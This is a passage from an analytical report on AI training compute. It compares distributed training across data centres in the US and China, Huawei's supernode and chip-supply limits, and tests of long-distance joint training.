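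Building the link to tolerate more downtime added only another 6%. Better coding could in theory make it 2.8 times faster still, but most of the available gain comes from sending fewer bits, which DiLoCo's developers already do.

Reddy also found two ways a run could fail. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor, and a language model's training collapsed when one in a million of the bits in these factors was wrong. Rounding errors can also build up. With 4-bit numbers, the penalty grew from 1.8% after 40 exchanges to 86% after 640, because the copies at different sites gradually diverged from the central one. The penalty disappeared when the central copy used the same rounded update it sent to the sites, which requires no extra bandwidth.

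All of this is simulation, and most of it used a network with only 22,000 weights. The language model had 70 million weights and was far from fully trained. Google's test of 4-bit numbers is therefore better evidence about precision, and Reddy's calculations are more useful for estimating how much data a fibre can carry.

### Training runs across several sites

Much less is publicly known about real frontier runs. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* says Google has confirmed that it trained the first Gemini across multiple sites, with several clusters at each. Each group of 4,096 Google chips held one copy of the model, and the groups exchanged gradients through data parallelism. SemiAnalysis also reports that Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra, the largest version, at several data centres.

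Training at "multiple sites" can still mean that the sites are close together. Google later trained Gemini 2.5 in several buildings, which Epoch AI believes were near each other and possibly on one campus. According to Lockwood, OpenAI confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Lockwood also quotes an OpenAI paper about jobs that occupy several data centres on the same electricity grid. None of this shows that either company has trained a leading model across a continent.

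The clearest public test over a long distance came in 2025, when Nvidia trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on about 3,000 chips split between two data centres roughly 1,000 km apart. Training ran at over 96% of the speed Nvidia had measured with the same number of chips at one site. The run used ordinary data parallelism, but overlapped communication between the sites with communication within each site.

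The test supports Epoch AI's argument that distance alone isn't the obstacle, but it used only 3,000 chips, which is few by current standards, and it doesn't show that 100,000 would work as well. With 100,000 chips and the same batch size, each batch would take about a thirtieth of the time, so the exchange between the sites would be much harder to overlap with computation.

Microsoft has built the most ambitious network for this purpose. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes dedicated fibre between two Fairwater campuses about 1,100 km apart, the second of which opened in October 2025. The company says the sites can work on one training job and finish it in weeks instead of months. Lockwood records that in 2025 a Microsoft executive put the whole network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second.

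If all of that capacity were available between the two campuses, synchronising a model the size of Llama 4 Behemoth would take about 0.09 seconds, which is trivial when each batch takes 18 seconds. Epoch AI's hypothetical model would need almost 3 seconds, more than half of its time per batch, so a run of that size would require either a larger network or a method like DiLoCo.

Microsoft has not named any model that it or OpenAI has trained across both campuses. Its chief technology officer for cloud computing, Mark Russinovich, said that developers would need to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Smaller companies have begun to build similar links. DriveNets, which makes networking software, claims that the link it built for the cloud company WhiteFiber is the first commercial one (Haim, 2026, *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*).

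The frontier runs disclosed in 2026 don't seem to have needed such links. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at the Abilene campus, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, 2026). OpenAI hasn't said whether those chips were all at one site.

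The 100,000 chips used to train GPT-6 Astra could all have been at one site. They were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell family, so together they provide about 250,000 H100e. Abilene now has about four times that much compute, and Epoch AI puts Microsoft's Atlanta campus at 769,000 H100e. The largest American sites have therefore grown faster than the largest disclosed run. Ulanqab has 123,000 H100e, about half of what GPT-6 Astra used, so a Chinese developer with that site to itself would need about twice as long for the same run, assuming equal utilisation.

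### Why developers still prefer one campus

Epoch AI gives several reasons why developers keep building larger campuses, even if a network between separate sites costs less than 1% of construction. Long-distance links are one more thing that can fail during a run. Engineers have to write more complicated software to schedule the work and save its progress. A company also has to get permits in several states and find workers and materials in each place.

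One campus is also safer if training methods change. Any method that works between distant sites will work on a single campus, but some future methods may need constant communication between all the chips. A company that had spread its chips over 23 sites couldn't use those methods at full scale. The current trend is towards synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which suit separate sites, but it could reverse.

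Electricity is the main reason to split a training run across sites. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to an American grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build expensive equipment for one customer that may go out of business. It can be easier to find a few hundred megawatts at each of several sites than to find the total at one. Epoch AI cites an estimate that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if the centres agreed to reduce their power use for about 22 hours a year.

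Epoch AI expected in 2025 that companies would build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and use distributed clusters for projects above 10 gigawatts. Colossus 2 has since passed one gigawatt, and Microsoft plans more than two at its Wisconsin campus. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that clusters of over 100,000 chips are already outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join them. Yet Colossus 2 has over 400,000 chips on one campus, so the limit on a single site's size seems to depend heavily on how much power a company can get there.

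### Using the largest site as a measure

A developer with dedicated fibre between sites could probably split a training run of the size disclosed so far across two or three large sites with little loss of speed. This is plausible but untested for much larger runs. Counting only the largest site therefore underestimates the computing power that a company such as Microsoft, Google or OpenAI could put into one model.

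A large site is still valuable because it lets a developer use any training method without waiting for new networks or software. It also leaves room for larger training runs. If OpenAI had the Abilene campus to itself, it could use four times the compute that trained GPT-6 Astra without adding another site. A rival with the same number of chips spread across ten sites might eventually train an equally large model, but it would first have to solve networking and software problems that OpenAI can postpone.

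Site size also matters for distributed training, because each site has to hold at least one full copy of the model. That minimum is fairly low. The weights of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-weight model would fill the memory of about ten Fairwater racks, and training would need several times as many racks to store gradients and other working data. But a site that barely meets the minimum adds little computing power and still needs its own fast connection to the others. Epoch AI sees little benefit in using a thousand or more tiny sites, except perhaps to conceal them.

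A better measure of the largest possible run would add up the chips that one developer controls at large sites with fast links between them. For American companies, this total would often be well above the number of chips at the largest single site. Whether that would also be true in China depends on who controls the chips there and what networks connect them. The total would be much harder to check, though, because satellite images don't show how much data buried cables can carry or whether two sites are working on the same model.

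## How large a cluster China can build from its own chips

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, and even its best ones are much weaker than Nvidia's. A developer using Huawei chips needs several times as many at one site to match an American cluster. The largest cluster China can build from its own chips therefore depends on how many suitable chips Huawei can make and how well they work together.

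### Why weaker chips are harder to combine

Heim compares a cluster of 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs with one of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. At 0.76 H100e per 910C and 2.5 per B200, the Huawei cluster has 228,000 H100e and the Nvidia cluster 250,000, so their nominal computing power is nearly equal. But the Huawei cluster would need about 450 megawatts of IT power, compared with about 210 for the Nvidia cluster.

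The Huawei chips would also have to move more data for the same work. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (Liao, 2026) explains why. When a chip multiplies square blocks of numbers, doubling the sides of the blocks increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data moved only fourfold. If developers divide the work among more, weaker chips, the blocks get smaller, and halving their sides doubles the data moved per operation.

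More chips also mean more waiting, because a training step ends only when the last chip has finished. Suppose each chip has a one-in-a-million chance of a short delay in any step. About 10% of steps would then be delayed with 100,000 chips, and about 26% with 300,000.

Failures also become more frequent. If each chip failed once a year, as Google's researchers assumed in their simulations, the Nvidia cluster would lose a chip about every five minutes and the Huawei cluster about every 1.75 minutes. Cables and switches can also fail, and the larger cluster has more of them. Liao, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design company HiSilicon, writes that links and components routinely fail in clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators.

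### CloudMatrix, with 384 chips

In a traditional AI cluster, each server holds eight accelerators with fast links between them, and a slower network joins the servers. *UBEP* (2026), a paper on communication software for supernodes, explains that this slower network suits data and pipeline parallelism. A supernode extends the fast links to many more chips, which allows more tensor parallelism.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the largest supernode it has delivered in quantity. *StrataCL* (2026) describes its layout as twelve racks of four servers, with eight Ascend 910Cs in each server and two levels of switches. The first level connects the chips within a server, and the second connects the servers. Epoch AI reports that the links are copper within a rack and optical between racks.

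Each 910C can send 0.4 terabytes per second to the rest of the supernode. The network is "non-blocking", meaning all 384 chips can send at full speed at once. Nvidia's NVL72 rack is also non-blocking, and each of its 72 chips can send 0.9 terabytes per second. Traffic that leaves the Nvidia rack slows to 0.1 terabytes per second per chip. Huawei's links within the supernode are slower than Nvidia's within the rack, but a program can use over five times as many chips before it reaches the slower network outside.

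This helps with mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of the network's many parts, or "experts", process each piece of text. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves fewer on each chip, but the chips then have to exchange many small messages. Epoch AI thinks this could suit large supernodes, because the number of messages a chip can handle matters more for this work than the capacity of each link.

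Huawei's CloudMatrix supernode has about 1.6 times as much compute as an NVL72 with GB200 chips (290 H100e against 180), but it draws more than three times as much power. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 42 CloudMatrix supernodes would draw about 23 megawatts, or 0.55 megawatts each. An NVL72 draws about 0.15 megawatts.

Huawei had deployed over 300 of these supernodes for more than 20 customers by September 2025, according to *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by Xu (2025), one of its rotating chairmen. A year later the company put the number at over 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That is about 290,000 H100e. But customers in 2025 averaged at most about 15 supernodes each, or fewer than 6,000 chips, so the total doesn't indicate how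 large any one cluster is.

### Atlas, from 8,192 chips to a million

Huawei next designed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which can connect up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Xu said a machine of this size was hard to build because copper cables could join two cabinets at most, and optical cables reached further but failed too often. Chips in different cabinets also exchanged data at about a fifth of the speed Huawei needed, Xu said.

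Huawei redesigned the optical components and added a system that detects a broken path and switches to another in about 100 nanoseconds. Xu said these changes made optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their range to over 200 metres. Huawei also developed its own communication protocol, UnifiedBus, to connect processors, memory and storage directly.

Unlike CloudMatrix, the Atlas 950 can't connect all its chips equally well. Epoch AI describes three levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full machine. Each chip can send one terabyte per second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei hasn't published how much data one half of the machine can send to the other at once, which would show how serious this problem is.

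Huawei prepared a demonstration version with 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets for a conference in October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). That is the size of one of the eight groups in Epoch AI's description, so the demonstration couldn't test the connections between groups, which are the hardest part of the design.

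Huawei's statements about whether the Atlas 950 is in use seem to conflict. In September 2026 it announced that Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use. In the same week, Xu told journalists that supernodes with the 950DT, the version for training, were still being tested. He expected large-scale supply at the end of the year or early in 2027 (LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), a Huawei press release). The machines in commercial use may contain the 950PR, which has slower memory and was designed mainly for inference.

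The first cluster built on the 950DT began operating in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It serves overseas customers and cost about $150 million, which would buy at most 7,500 chips at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. That is fewer than a full Atlas 950 holds.

Huawei calls a group of connected SuperPoDs a SuperCluster. In 2025 Xu promised a SuperCluster with more than 520,000 Ascend 950DTs for the end of 2026. A year later Huawei reported that it was deploying and testing one with 256,000 cards, about half as many. If the cards are Ascend 950s, at about 0.5 H100e each, the cluster will have 129,000 H100e, slightly more than Ulanqab.

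At the press conference, Liao said that 200,000 to 256,000 chips is a fairly conservative size given the power supply of one Chinese campus, and that it suits the models of 10 to 40 trillion weights that Chinese laboratories plan to train. Memory alone wouldn't require such a large cluster. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 40 trillion weights needs about 640 terabytes plus working space, and one full Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 1,152 terabytes. The other SuperPoDs would mainly be needed to finish the run in a reasonable time.

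The Ascend 960 should have twice the arithmetic speed of the 950. Huawei originally planned to connect up to 15,488 of these chips in one SuperPoD in late 2027. In September 2026 it launched a smaller design, the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 chips. According to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), the main advantage of this design is its new optical parts, 5,500 of which replace 48,000 conventional modules. This saves over 550 kilowatts, or about 130 watts per chip. Huawei says the system will be available 99.8% of the time.

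| System | Chips | H100e | Link speed per chip | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (GB200) | 72 | 180 | 0.9 TB/s | Shipping |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 290 | 0.4 TB/s | Over 1,000 deployed |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | up to 8,192 | 4,100 | 1.0 TB/s | Training version in testing in September 2026 |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | up to 4,096 | 4,000 | n/a | Launched, with the first chips due in early 2027 |
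| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | up to 15,488 | 15,000 | 1.1 TB/s | Announced |
| SuperCluster, Ascend 950 | 256,000 | 129,000 | n/a | Being deployed and tested |
| SuperCluster, Ascend 960 | 1 million | 1 million | n/a | Announced |

Huawei expects its machines to lose some efficiency as they grow. The Atlas 960 SuperPoD would have about 3.8 times the arithmetic speed of the Atlas 950 but only about twice the total link capacity, and Huawei expects it to train models 3.2 times as fast.

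Even the million-chip cluster would have less compute than Colossus 2 has now.

### Meituan, Sugon and other domestic clusters

The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle a large training run comes from Meituan, best known for food delivery. In June 2026 it reported that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion for each token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 10^25 operations. Dean estimates that OpenAI's largest run of 2024 was about 30 times larger.

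Meituan didn't name the chip, but it reported that each one had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham infers that the chips were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar, since the 910C and the 950 series have more memory than the H800. A 910B provides about a third of an H100e, so 50,000 of them would provide roughly 17,000 H100e, which is small by American standards despite the impressive number of chips.

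Meituan says that grouping up to 48 servers into each supernode raised training speed by about 30%, and that the run finished without engineers having to return to an earlier version of the model. Cunningham finds the account technically feasible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. But Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took, how much of the chips' speed it used or how much time it lost to failures. Those figures would show whether a cluster several times larger would still work well.

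Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, has a larger system, with 100,000 cards, in Zhengzhou. It introduced the system at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, where almost every major Chinese vendor showed a supernode, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). A reporter who visited in late August found it had been running for over a month. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the system could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for AI-generated text if it ran only inference.

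Li doesn't name a model trained on the Sugon system or give the speed of its cards. If each card matched a 910B, the system would have about 33,000 H100e, or 76,000 if each matched a 910C. All 100,000 cards are in a hall of about 2,000 square metres, about six times as many per square metre as in an Atlas 950. Immersion cooling, in which the equipment sits in liquid, helps make this density possible. But running the cards in one hall doesn't prove that they can all work on one training job.

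The DeepSeek and Z.ai projects provide even less evidence about training. DeepSeek intends to use its planned site for inference, and filling Z.ai's one-gigawatt data centre would take nearly half as many chips as Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

### The cost of immature software

Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which developers have used and improved for many years.

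DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was more positive about Huawei in the investor meeting whose transcript leaked in July 2026. He reportedly said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators and that these were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio by modeling both companies' systems and found that the right ratio depends on the workload.

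| Comparison | Ascend chips needed to match one Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 |
| Peak arithmetic speed | about 5 |
| Inference | 3–5 |
| Training a leading model | 8–10 |

Liang's ratio is reasonable for inference, and therefore for much of reinforcement learning, but in pretraining Huawei's disadvantage is about twice as large as the ratio suggests.

The gap between 5 and 8–10 suggests that software, communication and failures make Huawei's disadvantage in training roughly 1.6 to 2 times larger than its weaker chips alone would. This estimate relies partly on Huawei's report that its Pangu Ultra model used 30% of the chips' peak speed during training on about 6,000 Ascends. For LongCat, Cunningham assumed the same 30% and that failures and delays took up 25 to 60% of the total time. Useful training would then have used 12 to 22% of the chips' peak capacity.

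China can still train large models despite losses of this size. Moonshot's Kimi K3 needed about twice as much computing as LongCat, if Moonshot used a similar amount of data. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run of K3's size in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 GB300s would need about five days. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model, so the developer would need the Ascend cluster for much of a year.

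Chinese developers may also improve Huawei's software by using it. Epoch AI expects them to find faults that Huawei can then fix, as American developers did for Nvidia. Huawei says it has already cut daily training failures by 70% and raised utilisation by half, but it doesn't give the starting level for either.

Chips from Chinese companies other than Huawei add little to the size of the largest cluster. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, and Moore Threads, Biren and several others also make them. Their chips use different software, number formats and communication systems, and Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model on a mix of chips from several of these makers. These chips are more useful for inference and experiments, which leaves more of Huawei's chips free for the main training run.

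### Memory and the supply of chips

Huawei's output depends mainly on its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Many of the 910Cs that Chinese companies use today contain computing dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its share in 2026.

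Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, roughly a quarter as many as Nvidia. The table below breaks down Huawei's chips by memory type. In the last column, each 950 of either version counts as about 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.76.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
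| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The newer 950 has a lower rating than the 910C partly because Huawei made its computing dies about 40% smaller. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced equipment than TSMC. The ratings overstate the 910C's performance for developers who train with 8-bit numbers, because the chip doesn't support the 8-bit format that the H100 uses and Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed instead.

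Only 240,000 chips, all of them 950DTs, are designed for training and use Chinese memory. Together they have the computing power of about 120,000 H100e, almost the same as Ulanqab and a twelfth of Colossus 2. Huawei would have to send all of them to one customer for that customer to build a 120,000 H100e cluster.

DeepSeek's order for 160,000 950DT chips is half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and delivery may take over a year, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). Xu told journalists that training on the 950DT would depend less on how hard Huawei promoted it than on "how much supply capacity we will have". Huawei can't meet demand in China and has no plans for a full expansion abroad.

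Chinese memory production should grow quickly, but Nvidia is also expanding. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output. The million-chip SuperCluster would need a full year of that production. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would produce only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

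Huawei has since brought forward some of its new chips and promised larger gains in low-precision arithmetic. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for the new schedule and still projects that Huawei will be about four years behind Nvidia through 2030, in both chip performance and the compute it produces.

### Better networks or more chips

For now, the number of good chips is a tighter limit than the extra losses from software, communication and failures. Using Cunningham's ratio for training, a SuperCluster of 256,000 Ascend 950DTs would train a large model about as fast as 26,000 to 32,000 GB300s. If Huawei removed all the extra losses, the same cluster would match about 51,000. Even then, Huawei would need about twice as many 950DTs to match OpenAI's training run for GPT-6 Astra, which used over 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. The 256,000 in the SuperCluster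 would already take 80% of the expected production for 2026.

The shortage is larger if several developers want clusters of this size. Liao expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train models of 10 to 40 trillion weights over the next two years. If each had its own 256,000-chip cluster, together they would need 1.5 to 1.8 million 950DTs, about five times as many as Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Even if Huawei put every Ascend chip it makes in 2026, including those meant for inference, on one campus, the campus would have about 880,000 H100e, or 60% of Colossus 2's compute.

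Networking could become the tighter limit on cluster size if chip supply improves. The largest reported training run on Chinese chips used about 50,000 of them, and a cluster five or ten times larger might lose much more time to waiting and failures. Epoch AI considers an optimistic case in which China expands memory production enough for Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. At that rate, Huawei could fill a million-chip cluster with a small part of a year's output, and cluster size would depend on whether the network and software could keep all the chips working on one model.

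## Whether China's scattered data centres can be joined

China could build a larger cluster without making more chips by connecting those it has already installed. Many of them are in small data centres with different owners, and some have been idle much of the time. The government is building a national computing network to make better use of them, and researchers in Nanjing say that data centres 2,000 km apart can train a model almost as efficiently as a single data centre can.

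### How the chips came to be scattered

In February 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to process data from the crowded east in western regions with cheap electricity. *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), an analysis by the Estonian think tank ICDS, finds that the programme has added capacity and made data centres more efficient, despite problems in carrying it out. It has eight designated hubs, one of them in Inner Mongolia, but by March 2023 more than 30 cities elsewhere were building or planning AI data centres, according to MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*.

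That year, so many Chinese companies were training their own models that people called it the "battle of the hundred models". ChinaTalk, summarising two Chinese investigations, describes companies and local governments buying chips because they believed owning them would guarantee profits. Many lacked the skills to run a cluster, and they put the chips in places with poor networks or few customers. By 2024 many of the model developers had given up, and demand for training fell.

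An Lin, a research director at Alibaba Cloud, sorted "10,000-GPU clusters" into three types. In a "fake" cluster, a company owns 10,000 chips but keeps a few hundred or a few thousand in each of several data centres. A "pseudo" cluster has all 10,000 in one building but divides them between different models. Only a "true" cluster can train one model on all 10,000 chips.

However, the small local projects seem to account for a fairly small part of the spending. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course for over 130 billion yuan of capital spending in 2024, and two state telecom companies planned to spend 84.5 billion on computing. Journalists found local-government projects worth at least 27.5 billion by October, about a ninth of the combined total. These figures are incomplete, but they fit the earlier finding that China's largest sites hold about the same share of national compute as America's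 do.

### Idle chips during a shortage

In the first half of 2024, Chinese AI data centres offered 1.7 billion chip-hours and customers used about a third of them. A year later, many centres were still running at 20 to 30% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which cites Reuters. China had scrapped more than 100 data-centre projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Officials had banned small computing projects funded by local authorities.

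Demand has since outrun supply, as Moonshot's closed subscriptions showed. There seems to be no national figure for idle capacity in 2026, but one interview suggests that some chips still sit idle despite shortages. Fang Lei, chairman of the cloud company DataCanvas, told Wang and Yang (2026, *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺*) that ordinary business customers seldom use more than 20% of the GPU capacity they rent for a single purpose, even though high-performance chips remain scarce.

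Fang's 20% isn't comparable with the one third from 2024 because it measures how much customers use chips they are already paying for. A data centre could rent out every chip and still have most of them idle. Fang's company also charges by the amount of computing used instead of by the hour, which gives it a reason to stress the waste.

### Sending separate jobs to spare machines

A national network could send each job to a data centre with free chips, or it could spread one training run over many data centres. Only the second would require the data centres to keep exchanging data, but press reports often treat the two as the same.

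If dispatching separate jobs to different data centres raised the share of chip-hours in use from a third to 60%, China would get 80% more work from the same hardware. That would increase the country's total useful computing power but not the size of its largest possible training run.

The National Integrated Computing Power Network, which China's state planning agency launched in 2021, is mainly a project for dispatching computing work to different data centres. Schaefer, in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026–2030 five-year plan, describes its purpose as pooling computing power and routing work to underused data centres. A related project led by Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen, combines different kinds of chips. The lab's director, Gao Wen, compares the goal to the electricity grid, where customers don't need to know which power station serves them.

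China's scattered data centres are still a long way from being joined. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper on training across data centres by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025), describes most existing platforms as online marketplaces that list chips and prices and match buyers with sellers, but can't schedule the work. Tom's Hardware reports that many data centres in western China have also missed the official target of a 20-millisecond network delay, which makes them less useful for services that need an instant response.

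### What the 2026 investment plans add

Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (June 2026) reported that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on connected computing hubs. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that in January 2025 officials had already forecast total investment of the same amount.

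Two larger figures followed. In July the state planning agency said it expected 4 trillion yuan of direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In September the industry ministry forecast 3.8 trillion yuan for all information infrastructure over the same period, according to eHangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). The forecast for computing networks alone is higher than the one for all information infrastructure, so the agencies must be using different definitions, and the two figures can't be added.

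Even 4 trillion yuan is only about $118 billion a year, while Trivium China puts the capital spending of the largest American cloud companies at $760 billion in 2026.

The ministry also set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing power by 2030. If the target is measured in 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 10 million H100s, or half of the AI computing power that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

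For large training runs, the most useful part of the plans may be who runs the new hubs. If one state company built two large hubs with the same chips and its own fibre between them, a developer could rent both from that company. But the telecom companies would have to run the hubs better than they ran their earlier clusters. According to ChinaTalk, they and local governments operated the clusters with the worst idle capacity problems in 2024.

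### The claim of 98% efficiency

The best-known evidence that distant Chinese data centres can train one model comes from the Future Network Test Facility, which opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical links. China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) describes it as a testbed where researchers and companies can try out new kinds of network. That is more accurate than Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025), which called it a giant computing pool.

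The network is "deterministic", meaning it reserves capacity for a job so that other traffic can't slow it down. *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (Jin, 2025), the original report in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes a demonstration with two channels of 50 gigabits per second, one deterministic and one ordinary. When the team added competing traffic, the deterministic channel kept its speed, while the ordinary one fell from 42 gigabits per second to less than one.

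The facility's most quoted achievement was moving 72 terabytes of telescope data in 1.6 hours instead of 699 days. That is a fast 100 gigabits per second, but the 699 days imply an old connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections.

Jin's report also claims that training on data centres pooled over 2,000 km can reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre with the same amount of computing power. It doesn't give the number of chips, the model or the exact baseline for that figure.

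The missing details are probably in the white paper by Zhou and colleagues, published four months earlier. It comes from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, where the facility's director, Liu Yunjie, also works. The researchers trained a model with 101 billion weights on 24 Nvidia H20 chips, split between data centres in Qingyang, in the north-west, and Hangzhou, near the east coast, and connected by more than 2,000 km of fibre. At best, training ran at 97.95% of the speed of the same job on 24 H20s in one data centre.

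The match isn't certain. Jin's report mentions a model of about the same size that takes 16 seconds per training step, while the steps in the white paper took over a minute.

| Data centres | Conditions | Sequences per step | Seconds per step | Speed compared with one centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Baseline | 30 | 60.7 | 100% |
| Two | No special measures | 30 | 68.4 | 89% |
| Two | Computing and communication overlap | 30 | 64.4 | 94% |
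| Two | Competing traffic, no reserved capacity | 30 | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two | Competing traffic, reserved capacity | 30 | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two | Link limited to 0.4 gigabits per second | 30 | 185.3 | 33% |
| One | Baseline | 128 | 210.4 | 100% |
| Two | No special measures | 128 | 214.8 | 98% |

The researchers used pipeline parallelism between the sites, which leaves some chips waiting at the start and end of every step. A larger batch spreads that waiting over more work, which partly explains why efficiency rose from 89% to 98%. The larger batch was a fair choice because it had 2.1 million tokens, far fewer than the 63 million DeepSeek used for V3.

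The test's main weakness is its small size. Its 24 H20s are equivalent to 3.6 H100s under the H100e formula. At the speed of the best two-site run, they would take over three years to process a trillion tokens, and Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 35 trillion.

A larger run would also need much more network bandwidth. All 24 chips formed a single pipeline, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that the bandwidth needed rises in proportion to the number of pipelines. In the same arrangement, 100,000 chips would form over 4,000 pipelines. At 10 gigabits per second each, the low end of what the white paper suggests, they would need more than 40 terabits per second in total.

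The researchers' aim is to help ordinary companies adapt existing models, not to build a frontier cluster. Adapting a model typically takes a few dozen chips for a few days. The researchers expect developers of the largest models to use at most three data centres, preferably in the same city and with the same chips.

### Larger tests and mixed chips

China Telecom and Huawei have tested joint training on a more useful scale, using 1,024 chips in two data centres 120 km apart, and kept the loss of performance to 3% (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*). Nvidia reported a similar loss with about 3,000 chips over 1,000 km. Both tests were far smaller than a frontier training run.

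Evidence for training across several chip brands is weaker. Shanghai AI Laboratory and two telecom companies announced a run on mixed chips over 1,500 km, but Zhou and colleagues complain that Chinese groups disclose few details of such tests. An earlier report by Morales, *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model*, relies on a social-media post by the analyst Patrick Moorhead for its claim that China had trained a model across several data centres and types of chip. It does not name the model or its developer.

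Zhou and colleagues published one run that mixed Nvidia and Chinese chips. They added four cards from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX to the 24 Nvidia H20s, and the time per step fell from 64.4 to 54.5 seconds, so the model trained about 18% faster with 17% more cards. But the researchers also changed how they divided the model among the chips, so the new cards may not account for all of the speedup. The test is also weak evidence of how a cluster made mostly of Chinese chips would perform, because it used six Nvidia chips for every Chinese one.

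### Obstacles to joint training

Bandwidth is the most obvious obstacle. *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes channels of 100 gigabits per second from Qingyang to ten eastern cities. Microsoft's network for its Fairwater sites has up to 4,000 times that capacity. Long links also tend to waste capacity, because lost data must be resent and the sender detects congestion later. On a 1,000 km test link between Nanjing and Beijing, better equipment raised the speed from 25 to 96 gigabits per second.

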